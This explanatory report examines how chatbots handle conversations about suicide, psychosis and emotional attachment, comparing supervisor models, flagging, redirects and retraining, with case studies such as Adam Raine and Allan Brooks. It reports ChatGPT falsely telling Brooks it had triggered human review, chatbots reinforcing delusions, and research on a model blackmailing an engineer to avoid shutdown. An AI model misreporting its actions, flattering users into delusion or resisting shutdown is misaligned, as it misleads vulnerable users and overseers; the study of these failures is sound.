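# Live intervention by a second AI model in sensitive one-on-one conversations

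## What a second model can do during a conversation

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and the role-playing characters on companion apps, hold private conversations with a great many people. Much of the talk is about homework, recipes and work, but some is about suicide, a belief that outside forces are planting thoughts in the user's head, or a growing attachment to the chatbot. Live intervention means having a second AI model read such a conversation as it happens and change what happens next.

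The *primary model* writes the replies the user reads, and the *supervisor model* watches the conversation. The supervisor can be a full language model much like the primary one, or a small classifier, which only sorts text into categories such as "possible self-harm" and "other". Developers can also do without live intervention, either by recording worrying messages for someone to review later or by training the primary model to handle them well by itself.

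### How a reply reaches the screen

A language model writes by repeated prediction. The software gives it the whole conversation so far, along with developer instructions that the user normally doesn't see. The model then computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, a list of perhaps 128,000 to 256,000 words and word fragments. The software picks one entry, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds, and there is no complete draft until the last one.

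Most products stream the reply, sending each piece to the screen as it is generated, so the user can start reading almost at once. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* warns that partial replies may be more difficult to evaluate. For example, a reply that begins "I understand why you'd want to disappear" could go on to comfort the user or to agree with him, and a supervising model that has only the first half can't determine which.

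Cloud companies let developers choose between more accurate filtering and faster replies. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the service holds back one or more chunks of the reply and checks them before releasing them, which is more accurate but adds some delay. Microsoft's *Content streaming* offers a faster alternative for applications that can remove text after displaying it. The user may then read a sentence and watch it disappear. This is tolerable in a shopping assistant, but in a conversation about suicide the disappearance itself matters, and the user has already read the sentence.

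A supervisor can act in four places: on the user's message before the primary model answers it, on the instructions that the primary model receives, on the draft (if the product holds one back), and on or around the text already on the screen. Microsoft's content filter for the OpenAI models it hosts runs both the user's prompt and the model's output through a set of classifiers. Checking a draft makes the user wait. Acting earlier shortens the wait, but the supervisor must then predict the primary model's reply.

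### One message, several outcomes

Suppose a woman who has chatted with the same chatbot every night for a month writes, "You're the only one I can talk to now." She may be paying a compliment, but she may also have stopped seeing everyone else. Suppose too that the primary model, without intervention, would answer, "I'm always here for you. You don't need anyone else."

With *flagging*, the system records or reports the message but doesn't change the conversation. The user still sees the bad reply exactly as the primary model wrote it, though flagging may bring help later. In a limited set of high-risk situations, for example, OpenAI sends safety notifications to parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's.

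A *nudge* is a note from the supervisor to the primary model, which still writes the reply. The note might read, "This user has mentioned losing touch with friends. Be warm, and ask about the people in her life." The user sees a single reply in the usual voice, perhaps "I'm glad you can talk to me. What happened with your sister?", and isn't told that a second model was involved. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a mechanism of this kind in ChatGPT. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT takes them into account when a serious concern comes up. A nudge can fail because the primary model ignores it or follows it badly.

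In a *redirect*, a different model answers her message. The reply may arrive more slowly and sound unlike the chatbot she is used to. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI began redirecting some conversations with signs of acute distress in 2025. It sent them to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

In a *rewrite*, the product holds back the primary model's draft while the supervisor checks it. If the draft includes "You don't need anyone else", the supervisor flags it and either model writes a new version. After a pause, the user sees only the replacement, "I'm here, and I'd like you to have somebody who can sit with you, too", and never learns of the discarded draft. Unlike a nudge, a rewrite can catch an error that no one could have predicted from her message.

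A *block* withholds the reply or ends the conversation, and she sees either a fixed notice or nothing. It is the surest way to keep a harmful sentence from her, but it may also be the cruellest response to this message, because the only one she can talk to stops replying.

A visible warning leaves the primary model's reply in place and adds a banner beside it, such as one with a crisis line number or a reminder that the chatbot is software. In a statement to Axios' *Study* (2026), Anthropic described classifiers that detect signs of crisis and "surface support in real time". A warning is the most open of these measures because the user can see that something has reacted to her words. But if the reply tells her that she doesn't need other people, she sees it next to a banner urging her to contact them.

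Products can combine these. A redirect may come with a banner, and a nudge may leave a flag in the records.

*Retraining* would change the primary model itself, so that it writes a better reply with no second model, no extra delay and no change of voice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a retrained model's reply to a message much like the invented one. The user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks him, tells him it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated scoring rated the retrained model 97% compliant with the behaviour the company wanted, up from 50% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the predecessor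 to August 15 and the retrained model to October 3, seven weeks later.

Gains like this mean that a supervisor has to improve on a primary model that already does fairly well. In 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, tested 77 model variants on more than 50,000 conversations in which language models played users in crisis. Other language models scored the transcripts. Recent primary models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

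Transluce reached those figures through the API, the connection that developers use to call a model directly. A supervisor usually sits in the consumer app, so a test through the API can miss it. In early 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues put suicide-related questions to five widely used models through different routes to learn whether safer behaviour comes from the model or from the interface around it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, documents large differences between API and app. Transluce, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the comparison, found that the apps were not generally safer than the API, apart from their banners with crisis resources. This result is discouraging for the hidden kinds of intervention, but it is not a clean test of them, because an app also differs from the API in its instructions and settings,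 and a simulated user may not trigger a supervisor as a real one would.

### How common these conversations are

OpenAI's latest published estimate, from October 2025, covers ChatGPT users active in a given week. The right-hand column below applies the estimate's percentages to a billion users because OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per billion |
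|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,500,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,500,000 |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. When OpenAI released the percentages, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied them to a total of more than 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people in each of the two larger groups. The higher counts in the table are accurate only if the shares have stayed the same while ChatGPT grew and its models changed.

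OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that because these events are so rare, a small difference in measurement changes the result a good deal. Definitions matter even more. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarised an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the share about mental health was 0.21% under a strict definition and 4.90% under a loose one, with the same classifier used for both. That analysis counted all conversations about mental health, not only emergencies, so it can't confirm or refute OpenAI's figures.

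### What rarity does to a detector

Every intervention except retraining depends on identifying the conversations that need it. Three measures describe how well a detector does this. Sensitivity is the share of worrying cases it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning (OpenAI's figure of 0.15%), and a hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% screens all million.

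| | Truly worrying | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| No alarm | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 alarms, 1,350 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 12%. About seven of every eight alarms are false, even though the detector correctly clears 99% of harmless users. It also misses 150 people it should flag. OpenAI makes the same point about false alarms with a medical comparison: when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Raising the detector's specificity to 99.9% would raise the positive predictive value to about 57%.

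Live supervision is harder than the table suggests, because the supervisor must make a decision on every message. If 0.05% of messages are worrying, the original detector's positive predictive value falls to about 4%. Someone in real trouble will often write several worrying messages, which gives the supervisor several chances to notice, but it also has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm about each of the other users.

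The harm from a false alarm depends on the intervention it triggers. An unnecessary nudge may have no effect, since a capable primary model can read the note and continue as before, but an unnecessary block cuts off a user who was, for example, only discussing a novel. A developer can therefore let weak evidence trigger a quiet intervention, but should require much stronger evidence for any intervention the user will notice.

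### Why sensitive conversations are hard to supervise

The counts above treat each case as plainly worrying or plainly harmless, but real conversations are seldom that clear. "You're the only one I can talk to now" contains no alarming word. A question about how many tablets come in a packet doesn't either, but it is worrying if the person asking said goodbye to her friends an hour earlier, or last week in another chat. OpenAI's stated reason for its safety summaries is that a later conversation can look benign to a model that has no access to the earlier one.

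Current models handle obvious cases better than subtle ones. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Mpathic tested six major models on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians, and found that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, described chatbots' failures in chats with teenagers as "missed breadcrumbs". The chatbots got distracted by tangential details or offered a medical explanation for a psychiatric emergency. A supervisor built on a similar model may well make the same mistakes.

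Long conversations are harder to supervise. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). Within two months, the company reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. A supervisor must still decide how much of the earlier conversation to consider. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes conversations in which a harmful behaviour had nearly the same overall intensity but developed very differently from turn to turn. A supervisor that averages over the whole conversation would rate them alike, though one may be calming down while the other is getting worse.

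Filters that look for toxic language do little better than chance at detecting harm that depends on context. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) tested several on dialogues with this kind of harm in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*. Their main measure was the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful dialogue a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, scored 0.51, and Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used safety model, scored 0.59.

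The researchers' own method, GAUGE, uses no second model. At each step of a reply, it reads the probability that the primary model assigns to every word in an emotion lexicon. It then averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole reply to get a vector, **z**. Another vector, **λ**, learned from dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful, points in the direction of harm. The risk score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and computing it adds only 2% to 3% to the running time. GAUGE scored 0.67, the best result in the comparison, but it still ranks one pair in three the wrong way round.

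On a separate set of 299 harmful prompts from a child-safety benchmark, GAUGE let through 6% and Llama-Guard 97%. This test measures only sensitivity, so a filter that refused every prompt, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

Park and colleagues point to the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had formed a deep attachment to a Character.AI chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. When he asked what it would say if he could "come home right now", the chatbot answered "please do, my sweet king". The reply isn't abusive, and out of context it reads like a line from a romance, so a supervisor could miss the danger. Park and colleagues concede that a supervisor could also flag appropriate replies. "I understand why you feel hopeless" is a decent thing to say to someone in despair, but its gloomy vocabulary could give it a high risk score. A supervisor that flags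 such sentences would make the primary model less empathetic when the user most needs empathy.

An interruption can also do harm. A lonely user who compliments the chatbot and gets a suicide hotline in return may feel watched or foolish, and say less next time. When a user is in danger, it is still unclear whether the chatbot should break off or keep talking. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared how readily different models invite a person in crisis to keep talking. Breaking off may leave a vulnerable person without support, but a chatbot that continues may take the place of a friend or crisis worker who could intervene, when it has little power to keep anyone safe itself. Sentio calls for more research on which course lowers the risk. Until that research is done, whoever builds a supervisor has to choose without knowing which is safer.

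## Flagging without intervening: ChatGPT's alerts and human reviewers

Flagging lets a developer put off that choice, because the chatbot continues the conversation. OpenAI flags conversations in several ways, and lawsuits, journalists and outside testers have made many of the results public.

### Where a flag goes

A high enough score from a classifier produces a flag, and what happens next depends partly on who is in danger.

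If a user seems to be planning to hurt somebody else, the conversation goes to a small team of reviewers who know OpenAI's usage policies. The reviewers can ban the account, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may tell the police, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private.

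OpenAI can notify a parent of a flag about a teenager. Parents have been able to link their accounts to their children's since September 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI began notifying them about eating disorders as well. When it introduced the notifications, the company said that a small team of trained people would review each case before contacting the family. Since 2026, users have also been able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can contact if the user is in distress.

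ChatGPT's router, which can move a conversation to a different model, is separate from all of these.

### The case for leaving the conversation alone

A good argument for flagging without intervening is that a false alarm does little damage if it only reaches a reviewer. About seven in eight alarms from the hypothetical detector described earlier were false. If those alarms go only to a reviewer, the novelist can go on with her chapter, and the lonely user doesn't get a hotline number in response to a compliment.

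A person can also do things that no supervisor model can, such as phoning a user's mother. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, argues in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that someone who intends to die needs a human who is trained in assessing suicide risk and can get them into care. In her view, chatbots don't connect people with that kind of help.

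Finally, a company that records its flags can find out how often these situations come up and how well its chatbot handles them, and can use the results to improve the next model.

Flagging reduces users' privacy, which they may not notice because it happens out of their sight. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* opens with a woman called Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Users might accept the loss of privacy if the reading led to help, which depends on how much the reviewers can read, how soon they read it, and what they do about it.

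### More messages than the reviewers can read

The team that the Pulitzer Center investigated is tiny and cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. Hiring a few more people wouldn't solve the problem. If the hypothetical detector screened a billion weekly users, it would raise about 11.3 million alarms a week. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would get through 480 in a 40-hour week, so the company would need more than 23,000 reviewers. It would still need about 3,100 if the detector were perfect and flagged only the 1.5 million users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

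Five minutes is also a short time. Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old whose death is the subject of the NPR story, left a ChatGPT conversation nearly 1,800 pages long.

A small team can therefore read only a fraction of what a detector might send it, so the company has to choose what to prioritize. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Two of the best-documented cases date from those months.

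### Adam Raine's flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their complaint includes figures that they attribute to the company's moderation system. These figures are allegations, and no court has established them as fact.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's system tracked Adam's chats in real time. In his messages alone, it recorded 213 mentions of suicide, 42 discussions of hanging and 17 references to nooses. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family alleges that no human moderator stepped in.

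The complaint also points out that OpenAI has claimed up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds rare events. If 0.05% of messages were worrying, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.95% accurate.

Repeated flags on one account are much stronger evidence of danger than a single flag. Each flag from the hypothetical detector multiplies the odds that a user is in danger by 90, because the detector flags 90% of worrying cases and 1% of harmless ones. The first flag raises the probability from 0.15% to about 12%. A second would raise it to about 92% if its errors were independent of the first. Real errors aren't independent, because a novelist writing about a suicide will set off the same detector every evening. Even so, a rise from three flags a week to twenty is far stronger evidence than any single message.

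If the family's figures are right, the detector worked, but nobody acted on what it found.

OpenAI answered that the complaint quoted selected portions of Adam's chats that need more context, including difficult facts about his mental health and his life. According to PolitiFact, the company gave the court the complete transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either account against them. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That and the family's allegations about the flags could all be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line while the system behind it records the danger and alerts no one.

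### When people did read the flag

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Jesse Van Rootselaar, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). This time the flag reached employees, about a dozen of whom discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

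The authorities say that eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed her mother, her half-brother, five students and a teacher in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. Families have sued, and OpenAI says it is approaching the litigation with respect for the victims and the legal process.

The case concerns violence against others, for which OpenAI had its most complete procedure. Reviewers could read the conversation and refer it to the police. But they still had to decide whether violent scenarios typed into a chatbot amounted to an imminent threat, and a transcript may not be enough to tell. The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, since some people who type such scenarios never hurt anyone. The case still weakens the argument that flagging is safe because a human makes the hard decision, as that human may have little more information than the classifier had.

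### Alerts that did not reach parents

Unlike a reviewer, a parent knows the child and can check on them in person. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's research arm published a test of whether ChatGPT's alerts reach parents.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens, which launched on August 18, 2026. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the product is ordinary ChatGPT, not a separate model, with added instructions, classifiers and interface changes that switch on when OpenAI knows or suspects that the user is between 13 and 17. The institute had run its full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, so the results can be compared before and after. The testers used more than 4,000 prompts in total.

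The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of conversation about sensitive topics. The institute infers that the alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

If that inference is right, OpenAI may have had a sensible reason. Waiting for several signs is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, as the arithmetic above shows, and a parent who gets three mistaken alerts may ignore the fourth. But such a rule misses a teenager whose first worrying message is already urgent, or who opens a new account during a crisis. According to the Raine family, flags accumulated for months without any person getting involved. In this test, a plain statement of suicidal thoughts on a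 new account wasn't enough to get a person involved either.

The test was small, with about a dozen accounts, and adults posing as teenagers don't write quite as teenagers do. Outsiders also can't tell whether the classifier failed to flag a conversation or a reviewer looked at the case and decided not to notify the parent. The institute takes money from the AI industry, including from makers of products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

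The institute also found that after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases that called for it, across the mental health conditions tested. A parent therefore can't assume that a good reply will make up for a missing alert. The institute also registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A teenager who lies about her age when she signs up may therefore never get the teen protections.

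Some features worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it to them. Its main worry about the alerts was that they could give parents false confidence. A mother who has linked the accounts may take the absence of alerts to mean that all is well, and watch less closely than she would without the feature. Chakarian (2026) reported the findings a few days later in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. By then, OpenAI had also released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT.

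### Trusted contacts

Adults usually have no linked parent, so the trusted contact is meant to fill that role. In September, Chatterjee (2026) wrote in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the option is hard to locate and that setting it up may be too much for someone already in crisis.

A better menu would help with that, but it wouldn't make people less reluctant to confide in each other. Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025, before the feature existed. She had told a ChatGPT therapist she called Harry about the suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist. ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her family learned of the conversation only months after her death, when her friend asked to look at her laptop.

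It is unclear whether she would have named one of those people as a contact. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they can't turn to each other because they think they are a burden. Choosing a contact in advance may be hard for a user who feels that way. The feature will probably work best for people who set it up while they are well, so it would make sense for ChatGPT to suggest it then, well before a classifier flags any of their conversations.

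OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR in August that ChatGPT is trained to recognise warning signs, including indirect ones that emerge over time. It then refuses harmful requests, encourages the user to contact someone they trust, and gives details of local crisis services. The user still has to make contact themselves.

### Allan Brooks and the report that ChatGPT never made

An independent reader has been through the transcripts in Allan Brooks's case, whereas the two sides in Adam Raine's case disagree about what the transcripts show. Brooks, a Canadian father with no history of mental illness, came to believe during May 2025 that he had made a world-changing discovery. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*, by Wilkins, describes it as a new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT encouraged him, telling him that the fate of the world was in his hands and urging him to warn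 the US National Security Agency about security holes he had supposedly found.

Brooks broke free after about three weeks, with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). This is only one case, and Gemini was not supervising the conversation, but it suggests that a model outside a conversation can sometimes detect what the model inside it keeps missing.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to study the full record of more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) begins after Brooks had realised the truth, when he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he doubted it, it said that his distress had automatically set off a critical flag and that it had manually triggered another.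 A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

ChatGPT had made all of this up. It can't start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged anything, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email. The flagging system was separate from the primary model, which invented a plausible story about it. This danger is specific to silent flagging, because a user who believes that help is on its way may stop looking for it. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of what it can do and testing whether it answers honestly about itself.

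Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He reported that he had suffered severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts, which made his message a clearer flag than a classifier is likely to produce. After an automated screening message, the company sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. He objected and asked for the trust and safety team or the legal team. The next reply explained that chatbots can make things up and invited him to click thumbs-down on bad answers. He tried again with files of excerpts, and OpenAI still didn't engage with the details.

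Brooks's case also suggests that flagging a conversation without intervening can let harm continue. The conversation itself was harming him, and every day it continued made things worse.

### Running the detectors afterwards

The argument from data holds up better in these cases. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on the Brooks transcripts. OpenAI had developed them with the MIT Media Lab to study emotional conversations and released them publicly in March 2025, two months before Brooks's crisis. The classifiers use a language model to answer questions about a message, such as whether a reply over-validates the user. In a sample of 200 messages, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

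These classifiers assess the chatbot's replies, so they can detect a problem there even when the user sounds cheerful. But the high percentages don't show that the classifiers would make good alarms. Chatbots often agree with people, so the classifiers might also flag many harmless conversations about wedding speeches or business plans. Testing this would require running them on ordinary chats and comparing the rates.

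Adler did his analysis after the event, so it could not help Brooks. StationLM's *FT Tech Tonic*, a summary of a Financial Times podcast, quotes him as saying that OpenAI built this tooling and, "as far as I can tell", had not put it into practice. A company could run such classifiers during a conversation to trigger a nudge or a warning. It could also run them on old conversations to find behaviors to train out of the primary model, though this would not help the people in those conversations.

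## Retraining the primary model instead

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, with a version retrained to respond better to signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts and unhealthy attachment. The company published scores from before and after the update, so it is a good case for judging how much a developer can achieve without a second model supervising the conversation.

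### How OpenAI made the update

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Then, in post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, typically by giving it examples of good replies, or by scoring its replies and making replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The October update changed the post-training.

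OpenAI first wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of sensitive conversation and the replies it does and doesn't want from its models. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped over several months. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated or analysed different models' replies.

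In one of OpenAI's examples of the kind of reply it wanted, a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting him and putting thoughts in his head. The retrained model replies that it takes his fear seriously, but that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then suggests a breathing exercise, gives him the number of a crisis line and asks what frightens him most. The difficulty is that the model has to accept his fear while rejecting his belief in the same few sentences.

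OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to grade it. This keeps training and testing consistent, but if a guide is wrong about what helps a distressed person, the model will learn the mistake and get a high score for it.

### What the scores measure

OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Automated score on hard cases, before and after | Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians |
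|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, and the last compares it with the older GPT-4o.

The automated scores look the most impressive. In the first row, failures fell from 73% of test conversations to 8%. But the addendum to the GPT-5 system card defines the measure as the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, so a cold or useless reply could pass. The gains were smaller on the addendum's two self-harm tests. The score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

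Clinicians rated about 1,800 replies and found a smaller improvement than the automated grader did, although they used a different baseline. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the replies. An automated score of 97% is therefore a better measure of how well the model follows OpenAI's guide than of how many clinicians would approve of its replies.

The fall in poor responses during real use matters most, but OpenAI can only measure it in conversations that its detectors find. If the model still responds badly when someone hints at suicide in words that no classifier recognises, the figure leaves those failures out. The self-harm figure also covers a period in which OpenAI was introducing other safeguards, including wider access to crisis hotlines, redirection of some conversations to safer models and reminders to take breaks. Retraining may account for most of the fall, but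 its effect can't be separated from the effects of those safeguards using this figure.

### From hard cases to ordinary use

OpenAI built its tests around conversations that its existing models were getting wrong. This is a sensible way to measure progress, because a test that every model passes wouldn't show any difference between them. But because of this selection, the August model's score of 27% doesn't mean that it failed 73% of the people who showed signs of psychosis. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

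Choosing the cases this way also favors the newer model. If a teacher collects a hundred questions that one pupil got wrong, almost any other pupil will do better on them, even one who is no better overall. The fall in real use suggests that the model did improve, but some of the jump from 27% to 92% may come from how the cases were chosen.

OpenAI also published the 65% reduction without the starting rate, so readers can't calculate how many users still receive bad replies. If 10% of the 1.5 million weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning had received a bad reply, the reduction would lower that number from 150,000 to 52,500. If only 1% had, it would fall from 15,000 to 5,250.

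The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, lost some of these gains. In its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI reports that the model scored 88.3% on mental health and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 94.4% and 98.6% for the October model. The failure rate doubled on the first test and almost quadrupled on the second, though both rates were still far below the August model's. OpenAI lists the August model's emotional reliance score as 68.8% in this card but 50.7% in the addendum, so the scores in the two documents aren't directly comparable.

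The card also includes GPT-5 Thinking, the kind of reasoning model OpenAI had begun redirecting distressed users to. It scored 46.6% on mental health, about half the retrained model's score. Retraining one model evidently didn't improve the other, so a developer that offers several has to retrain each of them.

### Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI has since changed its tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing new scores with those in earlier cards. OpenAI tested Astra without outside safeguards and found that it matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety category. The tests included conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may be in danger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, adds tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. It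 also adds MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts to cover everyday difficulties as well as emergencies.

The best comparison across all three companies is Transluce's test, which put 157 simulated users in conversation with each company's models and scored 14 behaviours. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania far less than older models from all three companies, almost never endorsed suicide, and put users in touch with human help more often. These results come from the API, so they mostly reflect the primary models themselves. But they can't show how much of the improvement came from safety training, because the newer models are also more capable in general.

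Most of the remaining failures occurred when the user asked for help with a task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when the details suggested the user was writing about himself, and a few helped with farewell notes. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting the distress behind such requests.

A smaller study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, also found an improvement. Two research assistants and a model judge graded 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the chat interface that people use, ChatGPT-5 flattered users less than ChatGPT-4o, escalated less and reinforced fewer delusions.

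### How far the training carries over

No developer can write an ideal reply to everything a distressed person might say, so retraining only works if the model applies what it has learned to new situations. The most detailed evidence on this comes from research on a different problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where an AI working for a company could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

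The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much training text as well reduced it to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In these, a user described his own ethical dilemma and the AI gave him careful advice, so the AI itself faced no temptation. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test had improved the test score without improving separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

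The same could happen in sensitive conversations. A model trained on thousands of plain statements of suicidal intent might learn to handle those but still help with a farewell note, roughly the pattern Transluce found. Another possible explanation is that developers want their models to help novelists write about suicide and have accepted that this will lead to some mistakes. If the blackmail results carry over, a model would learn more from clinicians' ideal replies when those replies make the reasons clear, such as why the model won't agree that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts.

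In the same study, misbehaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the safety training was attached to the character of Claude. A companion app that tells a model to play a boyfriend or a vampire may lose some of that training in the same way, although the study didn't test this.

The effect of a set of examples also depends on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the behaviour their developer wanted, then on examples of it. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the documents differed. Two companies could therefore buy the same replies from the same clinicians and get different results.

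Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Retraining compared with supervision

Retraining the primary model spares the user the delays, changes of voice and false alarms that a supervising model can cause. If a woman says she has no one else to talk to, a well-trained model can reply with a question about her friends, which does no harm if she was only being kind.

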